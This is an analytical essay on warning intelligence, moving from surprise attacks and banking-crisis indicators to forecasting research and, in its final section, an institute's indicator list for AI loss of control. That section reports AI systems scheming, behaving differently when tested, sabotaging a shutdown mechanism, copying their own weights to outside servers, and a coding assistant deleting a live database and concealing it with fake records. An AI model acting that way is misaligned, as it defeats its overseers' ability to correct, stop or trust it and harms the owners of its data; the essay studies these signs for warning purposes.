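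Each of Oster's reports was accurate when he made it, since Hitler did intend to attack on the date he gave, but scoring them by date would show a long run of false alarms and one hit. This damages a source's record just as the warning paradox does, though here it was the attacker who changed his plans. Whaley observed that Oster and other superb sources were unfairly marked down in this way shortly before their most important reports. He also found that attacks preceded by more false alerts were more likely to achieve surprise.

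The reports that came before the Korean War were less reliable. For at least a year, analysts had received about one report a month that North Korea would attack on a particular date, and the one for June 1950 seemed no more credible than the others. One true report in about a dozen gives a probability of roughly 8%. That might have justified a small precaution, such as alerting units near the border, but not a mobilisation. To pick out the true report, analysts would have needed a separate reason to think war was likely, and they did not expect a war.

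A warning without a date can also lose credibility. From the first week of October 1969, a weekly American warning report predicted a major North Vietnamese offensive in northern Laos. After eight weeks its writers dropped the forecast, though they still believed it, because readers had begun to question a prediction that kept failing. They renewed it in mid-January, and the offensive came in mid-February. The first eight forecasts were all false alarms if scored week by week, but if scored as a single forecast for the dry season, November to May, they were a hit with four months' lead time. Readers were in effect scoring them weekly, because the writers had never specified a window.

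In *Warning Intelligence* (1987), Grabo argued that analysts should give reasoned probabilities and report even a small one when the possible damage is great. They should not withhold a warning because the enemy might postpone an attack, or describe the worst case every time, because readers would soon stop believing them. She thought that if analysts had judged in early December 1941 that there was a 10% chance Japan would attack Pearl Harbor, commanders would probably have dispersed the fleet. That would have been the right decision under the cost-loss rule, because dispersing a fleet does far less harm than losing it.

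### Strategic and tactical warning

Grabo used "tactical warning" for warning that comes when the attackers are already moving. In her 1987 account, warning is strategic if it comes early enough for leaders to take countermeasures. Because this depends on what the defender can still do, the number of days' notice that counts as strategic differs for each threat. According to *(Re)defining Warning* (Proctor, 2023), a 1979 directive made American intelligence agencies responsible only for strategic warning, while tactical warning belonged to the armed forces.

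John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, two scholars of warning intelligence, put strategic warning between six months and two years ahead. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024) sets out the three tiers used in the 2017 handbook of the US Defense Warning Network, which handles warning for American military intelligence.

| Tier | Usual time before the event | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Months to years | Political and economic tension rises between two states |
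| Operational | Days to weeks | A state moves forces forward that it could use in a campaign |
| Tactical | Hours or less | Troops cross a border |

For AI, where the short range runs to three months, both of the lower tiers would count as short-range.

*Strategic Warning* (Davis, 2003), a CIA paper written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, divides warnings by their content instead. Tactical warning concerns a specific incident, and the analyst looks for evidence of who will strike, where, when and how. Strategic warning concerns a change in the level or character of a danger. It comes well before there are signs of any particular incident and is meant to help officials decide what to prepare for. Davis argues that good analysis can reduce tactical surprise but never eliminate it, so warning should be judged by how much damage it helps to limit, with accurate prediction only a means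 to that end.

Davis used the analogy of a householder, who cannot know when a burglar will come but can still put up lights, fit better locks and install an alarm. The householder has to pay for these measures without knowing whether any burglar will come. Davis cited scholars who thought a well-prepared government with no warning of a specific attack would limit the damage better than a badly prepared one that had been warned.

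A warning that a danger has grown suits dangers whose dates are hard to predict, including those from AI, because a government can strengthen its computer defences without knowing which model will make that necessary. But such a warning is nearly impossible to score for accuracy unless the analyst adds a probability and a time window.

Proctor, a former senior analyst for the Defense Warning Network, would drop "strategic" and "tactical" as categories of warning. People have never agreed on what the terms mean, and "strategic" tends to sound more important, although a government needs warning right up to the event. If strategic warning is defined as covering six months to two years, the office responsible for it also has an excuse to ignore a threat that seems three years away. And a time limit that suits armies may not suit cyberattacks, pandemics or new technologies, which develop at very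 different speeds. He proposes four functions instead.

| Function | What the analyst tries to find out or do | Decisions it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory warning | Discover new threats and judge which deserve attention | Strategy, budgets and what to monitor |
| Transition warning | Follow a known threat as it moves from possible to probable | When to start preventive measures or carry out plans |
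| Dynamic warning | Work out exact times and places during a crisis | Where to move people and resources |
| Explicit warning | Make sure that the person who can act understands the danger | All of the above |

Most indicator lists belong to transition warning, because analysts can write them only for threats they have already thought of. Proctor built the scheme by labelling and grouping ideas from writings on warning and consultations with practitioners, so it organises what people in the field already think. He did not test whether analysts who use it give better warnings.

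### Decision space

The Defense Warning Network describes warning as a way to protect "decision space", meaning the time and options leaders still have. Its model is a funnel that narrows as a threat becomes clearer and more likely. At the wide end, the threat is ambiguous and leaders can choose among many responses. Analysts mark the stages with four watch conditions, from 4 (conditions in which a crisis could arise) through 3 (a potential crisis) and 2 (a probable crisis) to 1 (an imminent crisis).

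Proctor points out the dilemma this creates. When leaders have plenty of room to act, the warning is usually too ambiguous to persuade them, and by the time analysts are confident enough to convince them, there may be little left to decide. Yet the model assumes that ambiguity falls as the event approaches, which Grabo had disputed decades earlier.

His own criticism is that the funnel implies steady progress from one stage to the next. He suggests plotting how close a threat seems over time, to show other patterns. Some threats stay distant for years and then escalate within days after a shock. Others come close and stay there, such as an economy that has seemed a month from collapse for three years, and wear out the people watching. A yearly military exercise produces a wave, with the signs of war rising and falling each time. An AI equivalent might be a company that tests every new model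 intensively before release, so that heavy testing is only weak evidence that a particular model is dangerous.

### Four cases

The first Soviet atomic bomb is the closest of these cases to a forecast about technology. Historians usually cite a CIA estimate from the late 1940s that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest possible date. The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, almost four years before the most probable date and about ten months before the earliest. The CIA was right that the Soviet Union would get the bomb but expected it too late, whereas analysts watching armies tended to expect events too soon. The CIA's analysts could see little of the Soviet programme and did not know how much its scientists had learned from spies inside the American one. A rival AI developer could similarly shorten its path by copying a method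 or stealing a model. However, a single case is not enough to establish how often technical forecasts predict too late a date.

In 1968, American analysts watched the preparations for the invasion of Czechoslovakia but became less confident in their warnings before it began. They made their firmest judgment around 1 August, reporting that Soviet forces were highly ready to invade if Moscow thought it necessary. Then the Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders reached a shaky political agreement, and assessments almost immediately emphasized the danger less. But the forces stayed in place, more troops moved into Poland during the first half of August, and the supply exercise that served as a cover story continued until about 10 August. The invasion began shortly before midnight on 20 August, and most of the few late signs reached Washington after it had started. Analysts had put off judging whether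 the Soviet Union would invade, apparently because they expected clearer evidence if it was about to. Grabo thought they should have kept treating an invasion as a grave danger for as long as the troops remained.

Before the Yom Kippur War of October 1973, Israeli planners counted on 48 hours' notice, enough to call up reserves and move them to the border. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* traces their mistake to the Concept, an informal checklist of what Egypt would need before going to war: the ability to strike far into Israel from the air and enough Scud missiles to deter a counterattack. Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, therefore watched the Egyptian airfields and concluded that the air force could not act before winter. Egypt had meanwhile dropped the idea of opening with air strikes and planned to send ground forces across the Suez Canal.

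The Israelis saw much of what followed. About a week before the war, Egypt called up four divisions of reservists for what looked like the exercise it had held every year since the late 1960s, and on 4 October it appeared to send 20,000 of its reservists home. Israeli commanders realised only on 5 October that this was not the usual exercise. They ordered a partial call-up on the morning of 6 October, the day of the attack, at least two days later than they had planned. The checklist did the most damage when it was used to rule war out. If a necessary condition for war is missing, war cannot happen, so one condition wrongly thought necessary can outweigh any number of alarming signs. An AI model could be wrongly cleared in the same way if its safety test covers only one route to harm.

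The warning before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was a success. American and British intelligence warned their governments of an attack three months ahead. Troops then moved towards the border in large numbers, and on 19 February, five days before the invasion, observers identified field hospitals nearby. The evidence grew as the invasion approached, which fits the belief that Grabo criticised. This does not refute her, because she claimed that evidence often fails to grow, not that it always does, but it shows that late evidence is sometimes worth having. The French and German governments, however, did not believe that Vladimir Putin was serious, and the invasion surprised them.

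### Signals, noise and whether surprise is inevitable

Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the attack on Pearl Harbor gave the field its best-known explanation for such failures. In her account, a signal is evidence that points to what the enemy is going to do, and noise is the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence around it. Historians can pick out the signals because they know what happened, but the analysts of 1941 had to do it without knowing.

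The Navy sent a war warning on 27 November 1941, but analysts in Hawaii expected Japan to attack Malaya. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* recounts that the Japanese changed their radio call signs three days later and that the fleet sailed under radio silence. A Navy intelligence officer took the missing radio traffic to mean that the carriers were still in home waters. At 7:02 on the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor, radar operators on Oahu detected approaching aircraft, and the officer on duty assumed they were American bombers. Each piece of evidence had an innocent explanation that fitted what people already believed. More data might not have helped, because it could have added more noise as well as more signals.

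Richard Betts argued in *Surprise Despite Warning* and related work that surprise often succeeds even when warnings have reached the people in charge, and that better organisation can make such failures rarer but can't eliminate them. Leaders may doubt the warning, fear that mobilising will provoke an attack, or wait for one more report. Much of the record fits this argument. The French military received a firm warning on 9 May 1940 that Germany would attack the next day. Israeli officials had information about Hamas's plan some 14 months before October 2023 and dismissed it as "aspirational". According to Davis, officials before 11 September 2001 had received and believed repeated warnings that a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States was increasingly likely, but they did not adopt protective measures to match, such as stricter screening of air passengers.

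Grabo accepted that warning failures were common but did not think they were inevitable. She wrote that there had been significant indications in nearly every important case, but people ignored them, misjudged them or failed to present them convincingly. People can learn to make each of these mistakes less often. She also thought better use of intelligence collection could have changed some outcomes. For example, commanders at Pearl Harbor had reconnaissance aircraft that they did not fully use to search for the Japanese fleet.

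Erik Dahl replies more systematically, comparing failures with attacks that governments stopped. He argues that prevention depends on precise intelligence about a specific attack and on leaders receptive to it. General warnings are common but rarely sufficient. His view conflicts with that of Davis, who thought American intelligence had neglected strategic warning in favour of tactical warning.

The two positions are compatible if they concern different goals. Stopping an attack usually requires knowing what it is and roughly when it will come, but preparation can be enough to limit the damage. A government that wants to prevent a particular dangerous AI deployment therefore needs specific evidence about the model and its developer, while one that wants hospitals and power grids to withstand AI-assisted attacks can start preparing without knowing when they will come. Having leaders who are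 receptive to warnings matters for both goals, and a better indicator won't make leaders more receptive.

### What case histories cannot show

These cases show how warnings fail, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how often. Disasters that came as a surprise become widely known. Grabo noted that when a warning works, nothing may happen, and that it is rarely possible to prove the warning was the reason. Proctor found that the lack of detailed studies of successful warning was a major gap in the literature. A hit rate calculated from the famous cases would therefore be too low.

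These case histories don't provide a false-alarm rate. If Egypt held five large exercises between 1969 and 1973, only the one in October 1973 came just before a war, so an exercise alone would have implied a 20% chance of war. A historian who looked only at October 1973 might call such an exercise an excellent indicator. The signs in Grabo's cases have the same problem. She called her examples representative, but every one ended in an attack. Elsewhere she lists crises that ended without one, including those over Berlin and in the Taiwan Strait. To calculate the signs' diagnostic value, someone would have to count them in those crises too.

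In hindsight, investigators see more signals than anyone could have used, because they have foreign newspapers that nobody had translated in time and reports that never reached the right analyst. They also know which opinions to look for. Grabo wrote that there had probably never been a warning failure in which nobody was right, and that the minority was right more often than not. But in a warning failure the prevailing view is wrong by definition, so any correct opinion had to come from a minority. The same minorities may have been wrong in all the years when the majority correctly expected peace.

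This objection also applies to her most useful rule for forecasters. She held that when a state suddenly builds up far more combat forces than it needs for defence, it probably intends to use them, or at least expects to have to. That may well be true, but testing it would require a list of build-ups compiled without regard to how they ended.

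## Warning systems tested on many events

Economists who study banking crises have data from many countries, covering both quiet years and the years before a crisis, so they can count false alarms as well as correct warnings. Historians of surprise attacks lack this kind of record. Researchers have built similar records for currency crises, civil wars and protests, and a few have scored large numbers of human forecasts. Some of these records are large enough to show how accuracy changes with lead time.

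### Banking crises

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, regularly publishes two warning indicators for banking crises. The credit-to-GDP gap measures how far the debt of households and firms, as a share of GDP, is from its long-term trend. The debt service ratio is the share of income that households and firms spend on interest and repayments.

Debt and debt payments can move differently. *Do debt service costs affect macroeconomic and financial stability?* (Drehmann and Juselius, 2012) gives the example of a man who earns 2,500 Swiss francs a month and owes 150,000 francs over 20 years. At 2% interest he pays about 760 francs a month, or 30% of his income. At 5% he pays 990 francs, or 40%. His debt is five times his annual income in both cases, so a measure of debt alone would miss the increase in his payments.

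Drehmann and Juselius asked what a regulator needs from an indicator besides accuracy, and set one requirement for timing and another for stability. They tested ten indicators on 26 economies, using data starting in 1980. They published the work as *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013) and then as a journal article in 2014.

For timing, a signal had to come between one and a half and five years before the crisis. The minimum allows for the year that international rules give banks to build up extra capital, and for the time officials usually spend watching a trend before acting. A signal can also come too early. Spain made its banks set aside extra reserves in 2000 but weakened the rule in 2004, partly because the banks objected. For stability, the signal had to persist, because officials find it hard to act on one that keeps switching on and off. It also could not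 become less accurate as the crisis approached.

*Aggregate debt servicing and the limit on private credit* (Drehmann, Juselius and Quincy, 2024) gives results by lead time. In the last four quarters before a crisis, the debt service ratio had an area under the ROC curve of about 0.94, where a perfect score is 1. Six to ten quarters ahead, it was between 0.82 and 0.91. The credit-to-GDP gap stayed between 0.80 and 0.85 over the full five years. The debt service ratio was therefore the better indicator at short range, but it was most accurate when it was too late for banks to raise capital in the ordinary way. The credit gap was better at long range because its accuracy fell little as lead time increased.

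The same two economists' 2012 article, which covers 27 countries, shows what an alarm implies about the chance of a crisis. They scored each indicator by its noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate, or the inverse of the likelihood ratio. For each indicator, the table uses the threshold with the lowest ratio among those that caught at least two thirds of the crises. The "chance" columns are calculated from these ratios, assuming that a crisis begins in 4% of years.

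| Crisis begins | Debt service: caught | Noise-to-signal | Chance after alarm | Credit gap: caught | Noise-to-signal | Chance after alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the first year after the signal | 68% | 5% | 45% | 80% | 27% | 13% |
| In the second year | 68% | 15% | 22% | 72% | 22% | 16% |
| In the third year | 68% | 33% | 11% | 72% | 26% | 14% |

An alarm from the debt service ratio raises the chance of a crisis in the coming year from 4% to about 45%. That is a very strong warning by the standards of most fields, though a crisis that year is still slightly less likely than not. The true figures are probably somewhat lower, because the method counts a crisis as caught if the indicator crosses the threshold at any time in the relevant year, which gives it several chances. The sample also had only about 25 crises, so catching one more or one fewer changes a hit rate by about four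 percentage points.

The difference in timing is fairly well understood. Debt builds up slowly for years before a crisis, so the credit gap is already high three or four years ahead and hardly changes as the crisis gets nearer. The debt service ratio also depends on interest rates. Changes in lending rates added almost nothing to it three years before a crisis, but were pushing it up quickly one or two years before, mainly because central banks had raised their rates. A crisis tends to come when borrowers can no longer pay, and the debt service ratio is a fairly direct measure of how close they are to that point.

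Lenders gave no such warning. In seven European countries, the margin that banks charged above the market rate fell before the crisis of 2007–08 and rose only after it had begun. If banks had seen the danger, they would probably have charged more.

House prices are an example of the instability that Drehmann and Juselius wanted to avoid. *Early warning indicators of banking crises* (2018), a BIS article, reports that the gap between house prices and their trend is most informative about two years before a crisis and becomes uninformative in the final year, when prices slow down or fall. At that stage, an observer can't easily tell whether the market is calming down or about to collapse. American analysts had much the same problem with the lull before the invasion of Czechoslovakia. The BIS economists therefore designed a combined indicator that gives a warning when a debt indicator crosses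 its threshold, provided that house prices were far above trend at some point in the previous three years. It produced fewer false alarms than the debt indicators alone.

### How well the banking results have held up

Later tests found the same pattern but a smaller difference between the two indicators. In the 2018 BIS article, the debt service ratio's area under the curve was 0.84 one quarter before a crisis and 0.69 twelve quarters before, while the credit gap's was 0.80 and 0.77. The debt service ratio again did better close to a crisis and the credit gap did better further ahead, but the article found no statistically significant difference between them. It also did not find the near-perfect accuracy that earlier tests had reported for the final year before a crisis.

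Drehmann and colleagues then extended the data back to 1920 for ten countries. Over the whole period to 2023, the debt service ratio had an area of 0.79 one year before a crisis, 0.77 two years before and 0.75 three years before. The ratio of credit to GDP had an area of only 0.61 to 0.65. That ratio has risen for decades, so a threshold low enough to catch the crises of the 1980s would have signalled a crisis almost continuously since. The usual remedy is to subtract a trend or use a growth rate, and three-year credit growth did better, at 0.68 or 0.69. But credit also grew quickly in the 1950s and 1960s, when none of these countries had a crisis, which made the growth rate less accurate. The debt service ratio was low in those decades.

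Loans in the 1920s were much shorter than they are today, so borrowers had to repay more of their debt each year. As a result, the debt service ratio was about as high then as it has been since 1980, although there was far less credit. The ratio kept working as an indicator through a century of financial change because it is tied to what causes trouble for borrowers. The historical figures are rough, however. For countries without records of loan length, the researchers used an average from other countries, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

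These studies may overstate how well the indicators would work in practice, for two reasons. First, researchers usually exclude crises imported from abroad, because domestic debt could not have predicted them. That is a fair way to test a theory about domestic debt, but a finance minister needs warning of both kinds of crisis. Second, the crises are not all independent. The 2018 article compared its indicators on 19 crises, but 12 of those were part of the global financial crisis, which makes them closer to one event observed in 12 countries than to 12 separate tests.

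A long window can also make an indicator look better than it is. In *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, an early draft of their work, Drehmann and Juselius (2012) found that economic growth appeared to predict crises when a signal at any time in the previous five years counted as correct. When they looked at each quarter separately, nearly all of this apparent ability disappeared. An indicator that fluctuates a lot will often cross a threshold by chance at some point in five years.

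### Currency crises and tests on unseen data

Most of this work uses a procedure that Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart proposed in *Leading indicators of currency crises* (1998). The analyst picks a variable, such as exports, and sets a threshold that balances missed crises against false alarms. Any reading beyond the threshold counts as a signal that a currency crisis may come within 24 months. The best indicators were exports, output, share prices, the exchange rate's distance from its trend, and the ratio of money in circulation to the country's foreign reserves.

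The Asian crisis, which began in July 1997, was an early test. Berg and Pattillo (1999) examined whether three models published before the crisis would have helped someone in late 1996. Two were of no use. The third, based on the signals method, did better than guessing but was still unreliable. Two of the method's inventors also applied it to data from January 1996 to June 1997 to see which countries looked vulnerable. Goldstein, Kaminsky and Reinhart (2000) wrote about that exercise and expected that predicting the timing of currency and banking crises would "remain an elusive task".

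Financial crises may be hard to date in advance because investors act on what they expect. If investors knew that a currency would collapse in June, they would sell it in May, and it would collapse then. Berg and Pattillo mention this as a reason to doubt that anyone can predict currency crises systematically, and Drehmann and Juselius make a similar argument about banks. They think the build-up of weakness may be detectable but the precise date is not, so they accept a signal anywhere in a window of several years.

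Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2018), in *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises*, tested whether more powerful statistical methods would improve predictions. They compared logistic regression, a standard formula that turns a weighted sum of indicators into a probability, with four machine-learning methods that can fit much more complicated patterns. Using 22 crises in 15 rich countries between 1970 and 2016, they tried to predict whether a crisis would begin between 5 and 12 quarters later. They fitted each model to data from before the third quarter of 2005, then tested it on later data.

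The machine-learning methods were nearly perfect on the old data, but on the new data they did worse than logistic regression and often worse than a rule that ignored the indicators. They had apparently overfitted to the few past crises available. The best model, a logistic regression with ten variables, would have predicted the 2007–08 crisis in many countries. This is good evidence for simple models, although the new data contained mainly one large crisis, and the economists who chose credit and house prices as candidate indicators already knew what had happened in 2008.

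### Civil wars, coups and protests

The Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the US government, has used statistical models to predict state failure since the 1990s. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes its best-known model, which covers civil wars and collapses of democracy from 1955 to 2003. The model has only four variables: type of government, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring countries and state discrimination against minorities. With a two-year lead, it distinguished countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable with over 80% accuracy.

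A model with such a score can still raise many false alarms. If 2% of countries become unstable in a given year, and the model flags 80% of those and 20% of the rest, only about 8% of the flagged countries will become unstable that year. That is four times the base rate and could help a government decide where to send diplomats, but it is a poor basis for evacuating an embassy.

The variables also change slowly. A country with a fragile, divided government and high infant mortality this year will probably have both next year, so the model is much better at ranking countries by risk than at predicting when instability will begin. The Task Force had collected about 2,700 variables, but only a few turned out to matter. According to slides from Parus Analytics, a political forecasting firm, a two-year horizon tends to favour slow-changing structural variables. Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021)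 later used the Task Force's data to build separate models for one-year and two-year horizons in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*.

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found in *The Future is a Moving Target* that the Task Force's model performed relatively poorly in more recent years. The Arab uprisings of 2011, which surprised almost everyone, did not account for the whole decline. The researchers concluded that the causes of instability change over time, and half a century of data from most of the world's countries had not been enough to produce a model that stayed accurate.

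ViEWS, run by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, forecasts at a finer scale. Every month it estimates the risk of political violence for each of the next 36 months, originally for African countries and for small grid squares across the continent. In *ViEWS2020*, Håvard Hegre and colleagues (2021) describe separate models for the near and more distant future, much as the BIS economists found that different debt indicators suited different horizons. They also scored the forecasts they had published between July 2018 and December 2019, and found that these did about as well as the system's forecasts on earlier test data.

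Much of the accuracy of such forecasts comes from wars continuing from one month to the next. A forecast that next month's fighting will take place where this month's did will usually be right, but it will miss every new war. A warning system is most valuable when it predicts changes in the level of violence. Earlier research had paid little attention to these changes, so the ViEWS team later held a competition in which 15 teams had to predict them.

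### EMBERS and dated warnings of unrest

EMBERS, built by a team led from Virginia Tech, is the clearest example of an automatic warning system that predicted dates. From November 2012 it used tweets, news, blogs and economic data from ten Latin American countries to issue warnings of protests. Each warning included the day, place, kind of event and group likely to take part. A separate organisation, MITRE, compared the warnings with protests reported in the press.

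*EMBERS at 4 Years* (Sathappan Muthiah and colleagues, 2016) reports that in the third year, about 87% of the system's warnings matched a real protest, the system warned of about 79% of protests, and warnings came nearly ten days before the news reports on average. In the first year, only about 59% of warnings were correct, and the lead was about four days. Lead time increased while false alarms fell, which is unusual. Changing the warning threshold can't do both, so either the system must have improved or the protests became easier to predict.

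It helped that protests are common. A warning that named only a country and a week would often have been right by chance, so the evaluators also scored the exact place, the date, the type of event and the participants. More important, protest organisers usually want others to come, so they announce the date. One part of EMBERS searched for these announcements, which is why the system could give dates. By contrast, an army planning a surprise attack tries to hide the date, and nobody sets the date of a banking crisis in advance.

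### Human forecasters

Intelligence analysts have done better in systematic tests than their famous failures suggest. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were very good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, and senior analysts were better than junior ones. Their main fault was too little confidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they forecast, and those they called unlikely less often, especially when the question was difficult or important to policymakers. Adjusting the stated probabilities afterwards could remove much of this error.

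This is consistent with the record of surprise attacks, because most of what analysts forecast is more routine than a war. An organisation can answer hundreds of ordinary questions correctly and still get the most important one wrong. Analysts also choose many of the questions they answer, and may avoid those they can't usefully answer.

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament in which all teams answered the same questions. They forecast hundreds of events in world politics and economics, mostly between one month and one year ahead, and IARPA compared their Brier scores. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won. Each year it named roughly the best 2% of its volunteers superforecasters and had them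 work in teams.

Tetlock and Dan Gardner split the results by time range in *Superforecasting* (2015). Everyone did worse at longer range, but superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead, so skill roughly tripled the useful lead time in that tournament. But Parus Analytics rates the superforecasters as only about as accurate as the Task Force's model and another government-funded system.

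There is much less evidence about forecasts more than a year ahead. In Tetlock's earlier study of expert political judgment, accuracy fell towards chance for predictions three to five years ahead. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examined forecasts about things that rarely change, which gave experts a better chance. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists estimated the probability that particular countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years.

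Specialists were more accurate than generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting border changes. Accuracy also fell faster for border changes as forecasts looked further ahead. A plausible reason is that a nuclear programme takes many years and needs reactors, enrichment plants and trained physicists, so a specialist knows which countries have started one, whereas borders often change when a state suddenly breaks up. Long-range forecasting seems to work best for events that require long preparation that outsiders can follow, though two subjects are too few to prove a rule.

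### Whether structured techniques improve accuracy

Intelligence agencies teach analysts structured techniques, including indicator lists, that are supposed to reduce bias. Researchers have properly tested few of these techniques. The one with the best evidence is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which analysts write all the possible explanations across the top of a table and mark whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each one.

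Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or not on a problem with a known correct answer. The analysts trained in the technique skipped some steps, the evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, found that analysts who did not use the technique were slightly more accurate. In the same experiment, adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging across analysts cut the average error by 61%.

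Training in probability has a better record. The Good Judgment Project gave some volunteers less than an hour of instruction on base rates, averaging and common biases. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that the trained volunteers' Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than untrained volunteers' in each year of the tournament.

None of these experiments tested an indicator list. A list might help analysts notice signs they would otherwise ignore, or make them decide in advance what would count as evidence. It might also harm accuracy, as the Israeli checklist did in 1973. To test this directly, researchers could give a list to half of a group of analysts, ask everyone for probabilities on the same events, and compare the two groups' scores at each lead time.

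### What carries over to AI

Economists found 25 banking crises in about three decades by studying 27 countries. AI has only one group of leading companies, and they copy one another's methods quickly. A single new technique can raise scores across companies and benchmarks within a few months, so counting each company or benchmark as a separate case would be like separately counting the 12 banking crises that were really one.

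Political events are more plentiful, but the Task Force's model still grew less accurate as the causes of instability changed. AI methods change much faster than forms of government. An indicator that worked when companies improved models mainly through larger training runs may have stopped working once they began training models to reason step by step. Anyone using a statistical indicator for AI should therefore keep testing it on new events and trust a record from five years ago much less than a bank regulator would.

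The credit-to-GDP ratio tends to rise over time, as investment in AI and the computing power used for training have done for years. An indicator that keeps rising will eventually cross any fixed threshold and stay above it, so the alarm stays on. Measuring the distance from the trend solves this, but only while the trend is steady. Drehmann and colleagues warn that trend estimates tend to go wrong when the trend changes direction, often just when officials most need them. This is a serious problem for AI, because one definition of a capability jump is a change of trend.

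The banking studies support sorting indicators by time, since one indicator was better early and another, the debt service ratio, was better late. The debt service ratio improved because it measured something that brings on crises and that worsened as the crisis approached. Late evidence from house prices was useless, so lateness alone does not make an indicator better. A short-range indicator for AI probably needs a similar connection to the event. Tests of a finished model have this connection to dangerous deployments because they measure the abilities that could cause the harm. It is harder to name a quantity that must rise shortly before a capability jump.

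EMBERS is the closest parallel for predicting dates. Companies often announce a release in advance or prepare customers for it, so someone who collects those signs could probably predict many public releases to within a few weeks. This would not work for a model that a company starts using internally without telling anyone, and it would become less reliable if companies changed their release dates in response to the forecasts.

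## Indicator lists that experts have drawn up for AI

Several groups have drawn up lists of warning signs for AI, although nobody has measured whether such lists make analysts more accurate. Economists could search the records of dozens of crises for useful signs. No such record existed for AI, so the lists are based on expert discussion and published research. Each item is an informed guess about what will come before an event, and the main lists mostly leave readers to guess how long before.

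### Signs that people are losing control of an AI system

The list closest to intelligence practice comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The list is meant to warn of loss of control, in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. Between April and October 2025 the institute held four closed meetings with people from AI companies, safety research organisations, universities and policy groups. It also interviewed researchers and engineers and ran two crisis exercises. In February 2026 it published seven indicators and cited eleven kinds of observed behaviour as evidence that the indicators had begun to appear.

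| Indicator | Meaning | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to follow instructions | Models acted covertly less often when they recognised that they were being tested |
| Manipulation | Finding and exploiting susceptible people | Models learned to target users open to manipulation, even when these were only 2% of the total |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs | A coding assistant deleted a live database and created over 4,000 fake user records |
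| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions, data or human help beyond what is allowed | No case assigned |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing the wrong goal in new situations | A game-playing agent trained to collect coins at the right-hand end of each level ran past coins placed elsewhere |
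| Model and behaviour drift | Gradual loss of safe behaviour during use | A study of how ChatGPT's behaviour changed over time |

The institute says that all seven have appeared in experiments, research and real use, but it doesn't list any of its cases under unauthorised resource acquisition. The closest is an experiment in which models copied their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to outside servers, which the institute lists under scheming and self-preservation.

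Some of these signs probably appear whether or not anyone is about to lose control. The game-playing agent had learned the wrong goal but was no danger to anyone. The institute also treats insecure code as goal misgeneralisation. It cites a study that found security flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-written files, but gives no figure for code written by people. If an indicator is as common in harmless systems as in dangerous ones, its likelihood ratio is 1, so seeing it should not change anyone's estimate of the danger.

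The institute then sorts the evidence into levels, taking terrorism alerts and pandemic phases as models.

| Level | What observers have found |
|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1 (low) | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 (medium) | Several research findings that point to the same indicator, or isolated incidents in real use |
| 3 (high) | Similar incidents in different deployments, two or more indicators in the same system, or signs becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
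| 4 (severe) | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5 (emergency) | Control mechanisms have failed, corrections don't work and harm is occurring on a large scale |

These levels grade how widespread and serious the evidence is, and none is tied to a length of time. An official who hears that the level is 3 can't tell whether loss of control is a month away, ten years away or not coming at all. On timing, the institute mostly cautions that warnings from the scale may come too late. By Level 4, the systems may already be in wide use, and at the highest levels they may act too quickly for people to contain them. Since the description of Level 4 includes harm that has already occurred, only the lower levels can warn of the first harm.

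Mariami Tkeshelashvili, Ritika Verma and Steven Kelly, who wrote the framework, take no formal position on the current level, and it is hard to work out from their evidence. The coding assistant that deleted a database was one incident, which suggests Level 2. But the institute sees deception, scheming and self-preservation in behaviour of that kind, the assistant hid what it had done, and the owner lost data. That meets three of the four conditions in the first part of Level 4, and it is unclear from the scale whether all four are required.

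The three indicators in that case are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they all come from a single act of concealment and so are not independent evidence. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) makes the related criticism that researchers have mostly studied these behaviours one at a time in particular scenarios, which leaves open what combination would show that a system was approaching loss of control. The framework proposes 13 aspects, grouped under three factors, to be considered together.

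A reading on the institute's scale also depends on how much research is done. If twice as many researchers look for deception, they will probably publish more findings, and several findings on one indicator are enough for Level 2. The institute gives no rule for lowering the level when developers fix a fault or replace a model, so a count of past findings can only grow. The warning could then stay on indefinitely, as with the ratio of credit to GDP.

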